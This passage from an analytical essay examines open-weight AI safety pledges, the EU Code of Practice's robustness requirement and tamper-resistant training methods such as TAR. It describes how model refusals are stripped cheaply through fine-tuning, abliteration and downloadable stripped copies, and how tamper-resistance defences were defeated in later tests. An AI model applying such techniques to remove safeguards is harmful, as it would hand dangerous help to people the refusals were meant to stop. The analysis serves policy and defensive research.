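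The second premise is a fairly good description of how Meta protected Llama 2, but it isn't true of open-weight models in general, because data filtering also survives publication. A developer can also test a model and decide not to publish it. The Seoul commitments explicitly make withholding the last resort, so it counts toward keeping them even if it isn't a safeguard "on" the model. That objection would be fair if the pledge were only to train refusals. The UK government, which hosted the process with South Korea, put the promise not to develop or deploy models whose risks can't be mitigated enough near the top of its summary.

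The fourth premise is too strong, because most users never alter a model, and for them a refusal works as well as it would in a closed model. Many don't have the weights. A patient who uses a clinic's chatbot, for example, cannot remove whatever refusals the clinic has left in place. Others have the weights but ask for something harmful on impulse, and may give up when the model refuses.

Even a small obstacle deters people who aren't very determined, but ready-made copies of models with refusal already removed, and services such as Abliteration.ai, have left hardly any obstacle. Fewer people may therefore be giving up at the first refusal, though nobody has measured this.

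The last premise depends on what "empty" means. A promise can be empty because it is impossible to break, like a promise to be at home unless one is out, or because keeping it does no good. A pledge that requires only that safeguards exist at release is close to the first kind, because an afternoon of refusal training would satisfy it. According to the argument, the pledge is empty in both senses because refusals are easy to remove, but an obligation of means is easy to break and may do a lot of good.

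Cheap removal makes an obligation of means stricter. In early 2023 a developer might have said that it hadn't foreseen anyone fine-tuning the refusals away. That excuse was no longer plausible after Lermen and colleagues published their experiment that October. A Seoul signatory has to consider how well its mitigations work, so if it publishes a model's weights, it cannot assume in its risk assessment that the refusals will be fully effective. It also has to assess what the model could do without them. A company that tests the model only with its refusals intact has failed to assess a foreseeable misuse, even if no one is harmed.

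The pledge is even stricter if it is read as an obligation of result. A developer that releases open weights can then keep it only by publishing models that would be safe enough with no refusals, or by not publishing. That might be too much to ask, but a pledge that could prevent a major product launch isn't empty.

### How many people does a removable refusal stop?

An invented example makes the disagreement over the fourth premise easier to see. Suppose an open-weight model has a million users, of whom a thousand have harmful aims. Some of the thousand are willing to look for a stripped copy and the rest will only try the original. If p is the share willing to fetch a stripped copy, and s is the share of harmful requests that the original model successfully refuses, then

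number stopped = 1,000 × (1 − p) × s

The table shows the result for perfect refusals (s = 1) and for refusals that clever prompts defeat one time in five (s = 0.8).

| Share willing to fetch a stripped copy | Stopped, perfect refusals | Stopped, imperfect refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 720 |
| 50% | 500 | 400 |
| 90% | 100 | 80 |

With perfect refusals, the number of people who get help rises from 100 to 900 as the share goes from 10 to 90 percent. Refusal training is a useful safeguard with a serious gap at 10 percent and is close to useless at 90 percent, though even then it stops 100 people from getting help. The fourth premise is true only if the share reaches 100 percent.

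Nobody knows the real share, and download counts for stripped copies don't settle it, because they include researchers, hobbyists and people who find refusals annoying. The share probably also differs by type of harm. Someone who wants a cruel joke about a colleague may not bother to find another model, while someone planning a fraud for profit probably will.

The thousand people are not equally dangerous. Suppose ten of them want to kill large numbers of people and are also among the most determined. Even if only 10 percent of the thousand would download a copy with the refusals removed, that 10 percent would include all ten. The refusals would then stop 900 people, but none of those ten. The reply that most users never remove the refusals is therefore a good one for scams and harassment, but a bad one for the severe risks the Seoul pledge covers. The reply might be slightly stronger if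 some of the ten lacked the skill to find such a copy, but downloading one takes far less skill than making a weapon.

The same reasoning shows how a threshold affects open and closed developers differently. The condition for deployment is roughly

harm without safeguards × (1 − share stopped) ≤ threshold

Suppose two companies have each set a threshold of 100 units of expected harm. One hosts its model behind safeguards that stop 90 percent of the harm, so it may deploy a model that would cause up to 1,000 units without them. The other publishes its weights, and its refusals stop none of the harm that counts towards the threshold. Its model has to stay under 100 units with no safeguards at all, which is a limit ten times lower under the same promise. (Real companies mostly can't estimate harm this precisely, and the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on what a model can do.)

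The weakness of the Seoul commitments is that the companies choose the thresholds. They agreed to seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, but nobody has to approve the result. A company that wants to keep publishing can set a threshold so high that it never has to withhold anything. That would make the pledge undemanding for open and closed developers alike, whether or not refusals are removable. This is a better reason to be cynical about the commitments than the argument that removable refusal makes them empty.

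### Closed models fail too

If a pledge is empty whenever its safeguards can be bypassed, closed developers' pledges are empty too, since jailbreaks and commercial fine-tuning can defeat their safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* points out that AI companies know from their own usage data that people are already attempting cyberattacks and biological attacks with closed models. Closed models' weights can also leak, which would put those models in the same position as open ones.

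This reply refutes the claim that a safeguard is worthless unless it's perfect, but it doesn't show that hosted and open-weight models are equally safe. Suppose a jailbreak let 900 of the thousand people in the example get answers from a hosted model. On the first day, this would be as bad as 900 of them downloading a stripped copy. But the host could then repair or withdraw its model, whereas the stripped copy would work just as well a year later, when more people would know where to find it.

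A company that hosts its model has little more control in practice than an open releaser if it doesn't monitor its service, or if it ignores what it finds. Hosting also helps less if banned users can move to another company's model with its refusal training removed, which is part of the question of marginal risk. Still, a developer obliged to keep risk below a threshold after release can keep working at it if it hosts the model, but has to have met the obligation in advance if it releases the weights.

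### The dispute of July 2026

The comparison became a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and to reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July a group of companies published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

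None of the letter's 25 original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the following weekend, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier company to decline. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

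Besides the economic case, the signatories make a safety case for open weights. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. Outsiders who can examine a model can also find its flaws and develop safeguards. If a few companies control all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure and may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where publishing the code has often made it more secure.

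The comparison with open-source software holds only in part. When a researcher finds a security flaw in such software, the maintainers publish a fix, and most users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. Someone who has downloaded a model with its refusals removed in order to write malware wants the flaw and won't install the fix. Openness may well help researchers build better safeguards for the next model, but it doesn't help them repair the copies already held by people who want to misuse them.

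Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control.

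He disagreed about safeguards and defence. He said open-weight models are hard to guard, monitor and withdraw, and he doubted that open weights would make safeguards easier to develop. He also thought broad access to powerful models might well help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme.

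The letter's case for defenders is mostly about cybersecurity, and Amodei's case for attackers is mostly about biology, so both could be right. A company that finds a flaw in its software can sometimes fix it the same day, possibly with help from an open-weight model, but no one can vaccinate a population in a day. If this is the real difference, a developer would have reason to set a stricter threshold for biological knowledge than for hacking when deciding whether to publish weights.

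Each side also has a commercial interest, though that doesn't settle who is right about vaccines or software. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business, and that OpenAI is said to be lobbying against open weights even though it signed the letter.

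Neither side claimed that refusal training survives release. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules, as one of several methods that might make open-weight models safer, but he presented it only as promising.

His own proposal was mandatory testing before release for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. The results would show whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. The letter's signatories also praise rigorous evaluation, though they want any protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Mandatory tests would address the weakness in the Seoul commitments, under which each company chooses its own threshold and judges its own model. The September accord partly addresses this by bringing in outside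 auditors, but it doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Neither Amodei nor the letter's signatories said whether testers should remove a model's refusals before testing it, though this could decide whether an open-weight model passes.

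## The EU Code of Practice: a commitment that names fine-tuning attacks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further than any of these pledges. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against attacks, including fine-tuning. Mistral, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused to.

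### A voluntary code under a binding law

The binding rules are in the AI Act, an EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), since August 2025 companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", also have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

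The Code is one way for a company to show that it meets these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as adequate for this purpose. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must prove compliance some other way. Even for a signatory, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025).

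Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (fragment of text), so a model with 100 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

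Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that charging for commercial use disqualifies it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. This exclusion makes sense because publishing a model gives outsiders some of the information the documentation would contain but doesn't make the model harder to misuse. If the exemption covered the most powerful models, a company could escape its duty to reduce their risks by giving up control of them.

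### What Measure 5.1 requires

In Measure 5.1 of the safety chapter, signatories agree that their safety mitigations will be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking given as examples of such pressure. Signatories have to consider "the model's release and distribution strategy" when deciding what is appropriate. The measure still mainly requires effort rather than a guaranteed result, but that effort has to produce safeguards that withstand attacks to some extent.

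Two definitions in the glossary make the promise stricter than it looks. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives a company less freedom than the Chinese industry pledge, where the term is undefined. Anything listed after "including" is a minimum requirement, so a mitigation must be sufficiently robust to count as appropriate.

The drafters gave eight examples of mitigations. None is compulsory, and several are of limited use to a company that publishes weights.

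| Example in Measure 5.1 | Can an open releaser use it? |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Yes, and the effect survives publication |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Only on copies it hosts itself |
| Training the model to refuse some requests | Yes, but others can cheaply remove the refusals |
| Staging access, for example by withholding the weights at first | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
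| Offering tools that help others reduce risk | Yes, for users who want them |
| Techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees | In principle, if the guarantee also covers altered copies |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identification | Partly, since users can leave them out |
| Other emerging mitigations | Yes, if they work inside the weights |

Training a model to resist tampering isn't on the list by name, but it would fit in the last row.

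### Does publishing the weights lower the bar or raise it?

The reference to release strategy could mean that Measure 5.1 requires less of open-weight models. A company can't filter conversations with a model running on other people's computers, so it may seem unfair to expect as much protection from it as from a company that can filter its model's conversations. The drafters also clearly expected some signatories to publish weights. Commitment 6 requires companies to protect a model from theft until they make its weights public, and the example about staging access refers to withholding the weights "initially". If Measure 5.1 always required refusals that survive fine-tuning, hardly anyone could publish a model with systemic risk, and these provisions would have little purpose. On this reading, "sufficiently robust" would have to mean as robust as an open-weight model can reasonably be.

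The argument for a higher bar is that developers can't add safeguards to an open model after releasing it. An appendix to the European Commission's chapter lists release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for people circumventing or deactivating the mitigations. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must ensure that it is and "will remain" acceptable before proceeding. They can withdraw or recall the model, among other steps, but this doesn't help once thousands of people have copies.

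The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a legal analysis of a different part of the Code, but its method is useful here too. The method is to consider the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. The ordinary meaning of "taking into account" favours neither side. The surrounding text mostly supports the higher bar. So does the purpose, since signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The analysis also considers proportionality. Under the Code, effort should be proportionate to the risk. Apart from some relief for smaller companies, it doesn't depend on how hard a safeguard is for a particular company to build, so proportionality helps open releasers less than it might seem to.

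The stricter interpretation is therefore more convincing. The limit on acceptable risk is the same for everyone, but the release strategy changes which attacks a safeguard has to withstand. If a company hosts its model and doesn't sell fine-tuning, its customers can attempt jailbreaks but can't retrain the model. If the company publishes the weights, the model's refusals have to withstand both jailbreaks and retraining, or the company has to make the risk acceptable without relying on refusals. The stricter interpretation doesn't ban open release, so it also answers the best argument for the lower bar. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, or the EU's courts could still decide otherwise.

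### Evidence of robustness

The Code doesn't quantify "sufficiently robust", nor does it define the attacker who fine-tunes published weights. It does define the attackers who might steal unreleased weights. For those outside government, the glossary's standard is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ordinary refusal training would easily fail against such a group, since Volkov removed it from a 70B model for less than $2.50 of computing, about one 400,000th of that budget.

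The Code requires signatories to test their mitigations with state-of-the-art techniques, including under fine-tuning attacks, to the extent that they rely on them. Signatories also have to consider whether anyone has got round these mitigations and how likely they are to weaken. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the drafters consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests. Qualified outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

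The company then sends the AI Office a report that compares the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, one that testers have pushed to show everything it can do. For an open-weight model, this is close to the comparison Dombrowski and colleagues made between original models and versions stripped of their refusals. Under the Code, it would therefore be hard to justify testing an open-weight model only with its refusals in place. The dispute of July 2026 left open whether such testing is justified.

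If independent testers with a realistic budget and a free choice of methods tried and failed to modify the published model to give dangerous help, that would be good evidence of robustness. A high refusal rate on the unmodified model is very little evidence of it. Testers would still need to agree on how to measure robustness before they could compare companies' results.

### Complying without robust refusals

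A model whose refusals can be removed for a few dollars is not robust, but its developer may still be able to comply. Signatories define levels of risk by what a model can do, and in the full assessment process they add mitigations if the risk isn't acceptable without them. If testers can't get meaningful help with a biological weapon from a model even after fine-tuning it, the biological risk may be acceptable with no refusals at all. The developer would then have little to prove about its refusals, because its case that the risk is acceptable wouldn't depend on them.

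The developer would have to prove a great deal about the model's abilities. The Code requires signatories to consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Leaving certain biology papers out of the training data might help with the first. Hacking ability is harder to keep out of a model because it draws on the same programming skills that customers want. A developer that filters out biology papers may therefore still need a different safeguard against cyberattacks.

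A developer also can't assume that an open-weight model is as safe as a hosted one with the same test scores. The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, but not if known differences in safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The loss of service-side safeguards could easily be such a difference.

If a better model is already available to download, the Code exempts the developer of a weaker model from the duty to protect that model's weights against theft, but not from the duty to have safety mitigations. The developer can still use the better model as evidence that its own release adds little risk.

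### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi were not listed.

Meta signed the White House and Seoul pledges but declined to sign the EU code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, so refusing may leave a developer worse off. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so if a signatory publishes a small open-weight model alongside its large hosted ones, Measure 5.1 may not cover the small one.

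The AI Act still applies to companies that didn't sign the Code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office may well ask Meta or DeepSeek about fine-tuning attacks even though neither promised to withstand them.

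### When someone else changes the model

Someone who removes a model's refusals will usually have no duties as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Volkov needed 45 minutes on one processor to remove Llama 3 70B's refusals. Even at 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 2.7 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the amount that would make him a provider. Abliteration removes refusals without any training.

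The Commission expected few current modifications to reach the computing threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold spares a clinic that fine-tunes a model to write discharge notes from the paperwork required of an AI developer. It also exempts someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, because both use very little computing power.

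The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the computing threshold as only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the refusals from a powerful model could plausibly affect its systemic risk, so whoever does it might count as the provider of the modified model. The provider of a modified model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. It is hard to imagine the AI Office enforcing those duties against thousands of anonymous accounts on Hugging Face, so in practice it can expect only the original developer to plan for tampering.

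### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

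The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, along with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. About 20 received questions on copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). None of these reports mentions a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

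The questions about monitoring are hard for developers of open-weight models to answer, because they can't see how people use downloaded copies. The Code suggests alternatives such as watching software repositories and public forums. A company that watched these would soon find copies of its model with the refusal training removed. If its report to the AI Office had relied on refusals to show that the risk was acceptable, it would have to update the report. By Weidmann's account, that could have happened with Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

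The timetable is also better suited to hosted models. Signatories must give the AI Office their report by the time a model goes on the market, but the Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more working days. The company must still send an interim version explaining why it considers the risk acceptable, but the full account of its safeguards can come later. If the Office finds a weakness in an open-weight model after those three weeks, neither a fine nor a ban on further distribution would recover the copies already downloaded. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. That is probably its most useful power over open-weight models, because the company can still decide not to publish the weights.

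## TAR: training a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning

A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would let a developer publish a model's weights and still meet Measure 5.1 of the EU code. Researchers have been trying to build one for several years. By 2023 Peter Henderson and colleagues had proposed "self-destructing models". While training a small language model, they simulated someone teaching it a harmful task and penalised the model for learning it, so that misuse would later take more effort. In 2024 Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced representation noising, or RepNoise, which trains a model until its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that Rosati's team fine-tuned a protected model on up to 10,000 harmful examples and that it still refused more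 than 90 percent of the harmful test questions.

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They presented it as the first safeguard for large language models to strongly resist a wide variety of tampering attacks. They used it both to suppress weapons-related knowledge and to protect refusals, and it worked much better for suppressing knowledge.

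### Rehearsing the attack

TAR works a little like a lock maker who hires a burglar, watches how far he gets, changes the lock and calls him back several hundred times. The training goes like this:

1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. To suppress dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model so that text on the forbidden subject produced random activations, while it went on predicting other text as before. For refusals, they started with a Llama 3 model that Meta had already trained to refuse.
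2. The training program attacks the model by fine-tuning it for 64 steps, as someone planning to misuse it might. In each step the program works through a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.
3. At several points during the attack, the program measures how well the safeguard is holding.
4. The program returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the safeguard will hold better next time. The same adjustment also penalises any loss of ordinary ability.
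5. The program goes back to the second step and attacks the adjusted model. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because the program measures the safeguard after the attack but has to change the weights the model had before it. Calculating exactly how a small change in those starting weights would affect the result of 64 steps of fine-tuning takes too much computing for a model with billions of weights. As a shortcut, TAR calculates which change would have improved the attacked model and applies that change to the starting weights. This general approach is called meta-learning, which means training a model based on how it will respond to later training. Meta-learning is normally used to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but TAR uses it to find weights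 from which the model learns the forbidden task badly.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- θ stands for all the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack.
- E is the average over attacks drawn from a set the developer has chosen.
- D_TR is a collection of text on the forbidden subject or, for refusals, of harmful requests with good and bad answers.
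- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a number that is low when the safeguard still works on D_TR after the attack.
- D_retain is a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain is low when the model still handles that text well.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each half counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set them to 4 and 1.

The second half has two parts of its own:

L_retain = average over ordinary text x of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

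L_LM is the model's error in predicting the next token of x, the same quantity that pretraining reduces. The other part penalizes the squared distance between the model's current activations on x, h_θ(x), and its activations just after the first safeguard was added, h₀(x). This keeps the model's processing of ordinary text close to what it was at that point.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that a lot depended on the choice of L_TR. The obvious choice, which Henderson's team had made, is to maximise the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error shot up for the first few steps of an attack and stayed low in the later ones. For dangerous knowledge they maximised entropy instead, a measure of how undecided the model is about the next fragment:

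entropy = − Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible fragment, and Σ adds up the terms for all fragments. With four possible fragments at 25 percent each, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum. With one at 97 percent and the others at 1 percent each, it would be about 0.24 bits. A model with maximum entropy on a subject is guessing, and with this loss the model eventually stayed close to guessing through all 64 steps of the simulated attack. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used a loss that is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

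### What the first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the suppression of knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge that is related to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. Guessing gives a score of 25 percent. They attacked the biology version of the model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions in 24, usually for 500 steps, and ran each attack three times. The "best rival" in the table is LLMU, an unlearning method that did better after the attacks than the other three they compared.

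| Percent correct | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Best rival, average after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| Other subjects, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

TAR lowered the model's biology score by 42.4 points, and the attacks restored an average of 7.1 of those points, or about a sixth. With the rival method, they restored about three quarters of the lost points. Biology is the best test of the three subjects because the original model had too little knowledge of the other two to score even 50 percent.

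TAR also lowered the model's average score on other subjects by 10.6 points. None of the rival methods lowered it by more than about two and a half points.

The result for refusals was much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned each model in five ways and then sent it harmful requests. On average, the model with ordinary refusal training complied with 72.5 percent of them, and the one with TAR complied with 63.9 percent. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. Qi and colleagues call the reported benefit for refusals marginal and did not examine it further. A company that has promised that its model will refuse harmful requests would gain very little from TAR as it stands. It might gain more from suppressing the knowledge the model refuses to share, although leaving that knowledge out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues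 did in *Deep Ignorance*, is more direct.

Tamirisa and colleagues also ran the two stages of TAR separately. The first stage hides the knowledge, and the second keeps fine-tuning from bringing it back. With only the first stage's safeguard, the biology score rose from 27.3 percent before the fine-tuning attacks to 61.6 percent after them. With only the second stage's rehearsed attacks, it fell from 47.3 to 35.5 percent.

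Early versions of TAR failed against one kind of attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the attacks simulated in training, the model scored 29.7 percent on biology after the attack, down from 58.7 percent. They take this as a sign that developers can patch the method's weaknesses. The result is encouraging, but the developer of an open-weight model can patch only the weaknesses it finds before release.

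All these results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and training it with TAR took eight high-end processors. Many of the models that companies now publish are far larger, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the amount of computation that larger models need among the method's unsolved problems.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of their paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR's safeguards survived "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and gave results for 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, which supersedes the first, they claim only hundreds of steps and report results for 26 attacks.

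Tamirisa and colleagues describe the two mistakes behind the change in an appendix. The ordinary text they had used to preserve the model's abilities contained a good deal of material on the forbidden subject, so users could still reach some of the knowledge by rephrasing their questions slightly. The researchers cleaned the data, trained new models and no longer saw the problem.

The other mistake was in the software that shuffles the training examples, which used its own random settings instead of the researchers'. As a result, the test attacks presented their examples only in orders already used in the rehearsals. After Tamirisa and colleagues corrected this, the safeguard still held consistently for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it held in some runs and failed in others.

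They deserve credit for publishing the correction, and their revised claim is still a large improvement on ordinary unlearning, which failed in under 20 steps in one of their comparisons. But "hundreds of steps" describes only the tests they ran, and an attacker can keep fine-tuning past 500.

### The tests by Qi and colleagues

Qi and colleagues found that TAR's results varied from run to run. Their December 2024 paper tested both TAR and RepNoise on the models that the two teams had published, using only the kinds of attack the defences were meant to withstand. One of its authors, Peter Henderson, had previously proposed self-destructing models.

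Qi and colleagues first repeated the original experiments with the original software, running each attack five times with only chance varying between runs. The published results fell within the range they observed, so neither team had misreported anything, but the range was very wide. For three of the attacks on TAR, the published biology scores were near guessing in two cases and about 45 percent in the third. In the rerun, the highest of the five scores was above 60 percent for all three attacks, not far below the 70.5 percent of an unprotected model. At two of the three settings they tried with RepNoise, the protected model's answers in the worst run were almost as harmful as an unprotected model's.

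Other modest changes in the test conditions had larger effects. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with different standard software, or with slightly different settings, both defences failed more often and more completely. Changing only the format of the questions, without any fine-tuning, raised the first TAR model's biology score from about 25 percent to more than 45 percent, though the second TAR model did not have this weakness.

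Qi and colleagues also doubt that either method removes anything. In their experiments, the suppressed abilities largely came back without anyone reteaching them, so the model must have kept them. A low score on WMDP might mean that the model doesn't know the answers, or only that the test failed to bring them out. A developer who wrongly assumes the first in a risk assessment will underestimate what the model can do in someone else's hands.

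Their attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so strictly speaking they refute the claim about thousands of steps but not the claim about 500. They also object to the original paper reporting its results as an average over many attacks. Of the 28 attacks on the biology safeguard in the first version, 20 were variations on a single approach. An attacker needs only one that works. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25 percent, the level of guessing, and the twenty-sixth brings it back to 70. The average is 26.7 percent, which looks like a near-perfect defence even though one attack defeated it completely.

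The role of chance is awkward for a developer in another way. Zhang, in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis at MIT, found that the same attack can succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. Zhang regards this as a critical risk, because a single success is enough. The arithmetic supports her. If each attempt works with probability q, then

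chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a safeguard holds 80 percent of the time, each attempt to remove it has a 20 percent chance of success (q = 0.2). The chance of at least one success is then 67 percent after five attempts and 89 percent after ten. An attacker would need five attempts on average, so the safeguard multiplies the average cost of tampering by five. If one attempt costs $2.50, the total is $12.50, and only one person has to pay it.

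Both defences also address only fine-tuning, and neither team claimed that its method would withstand other changes to the weights, such as abliteration. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an evaluation of three small open-weight models, argues that resisting fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights to bypass its safeguards.

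A company that had used TAR could still fairly say that it had tried to protect its safeguards, which would help its case under an obligation of means. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that American tort law expects developers to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and that a model which anyone can easily alter may fall short of that standard. Since December 2024, though, the company could not cite TAR's published scores to the EU's AI Office as evidence that its safeguards are "sufficiently robust".

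### Why the protection wears off

TAR and RepNoise were early attempts, and researchers have proposed many more defences since. In *A Few Steps Further*, published in May 2026, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later by their count. They concluded that the defences share a weakness that better software and more careful testing would not fix.

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. The first strategy, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, tries to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. TAR and RepNoise use this strategy, as do Henderson's self-destructing models, despite their name. In the second strategy, true self-destruction, the model can learn harmful behaviour, but its general ability is supposed to collapse as it does.

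Whatever the strategy, the developer has to represent a future attacker somehow in the training. Some defences protect the model against any small change to its weights or activations, up to a set size. Others scramble the activations that harmful questions produce at the time of release, as RepNoise does, or train a link between harmful and useful behaviour so that strengthening one weakens the other. TAR and several more simulate a short attack. For these, the objective has the general form

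L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ)

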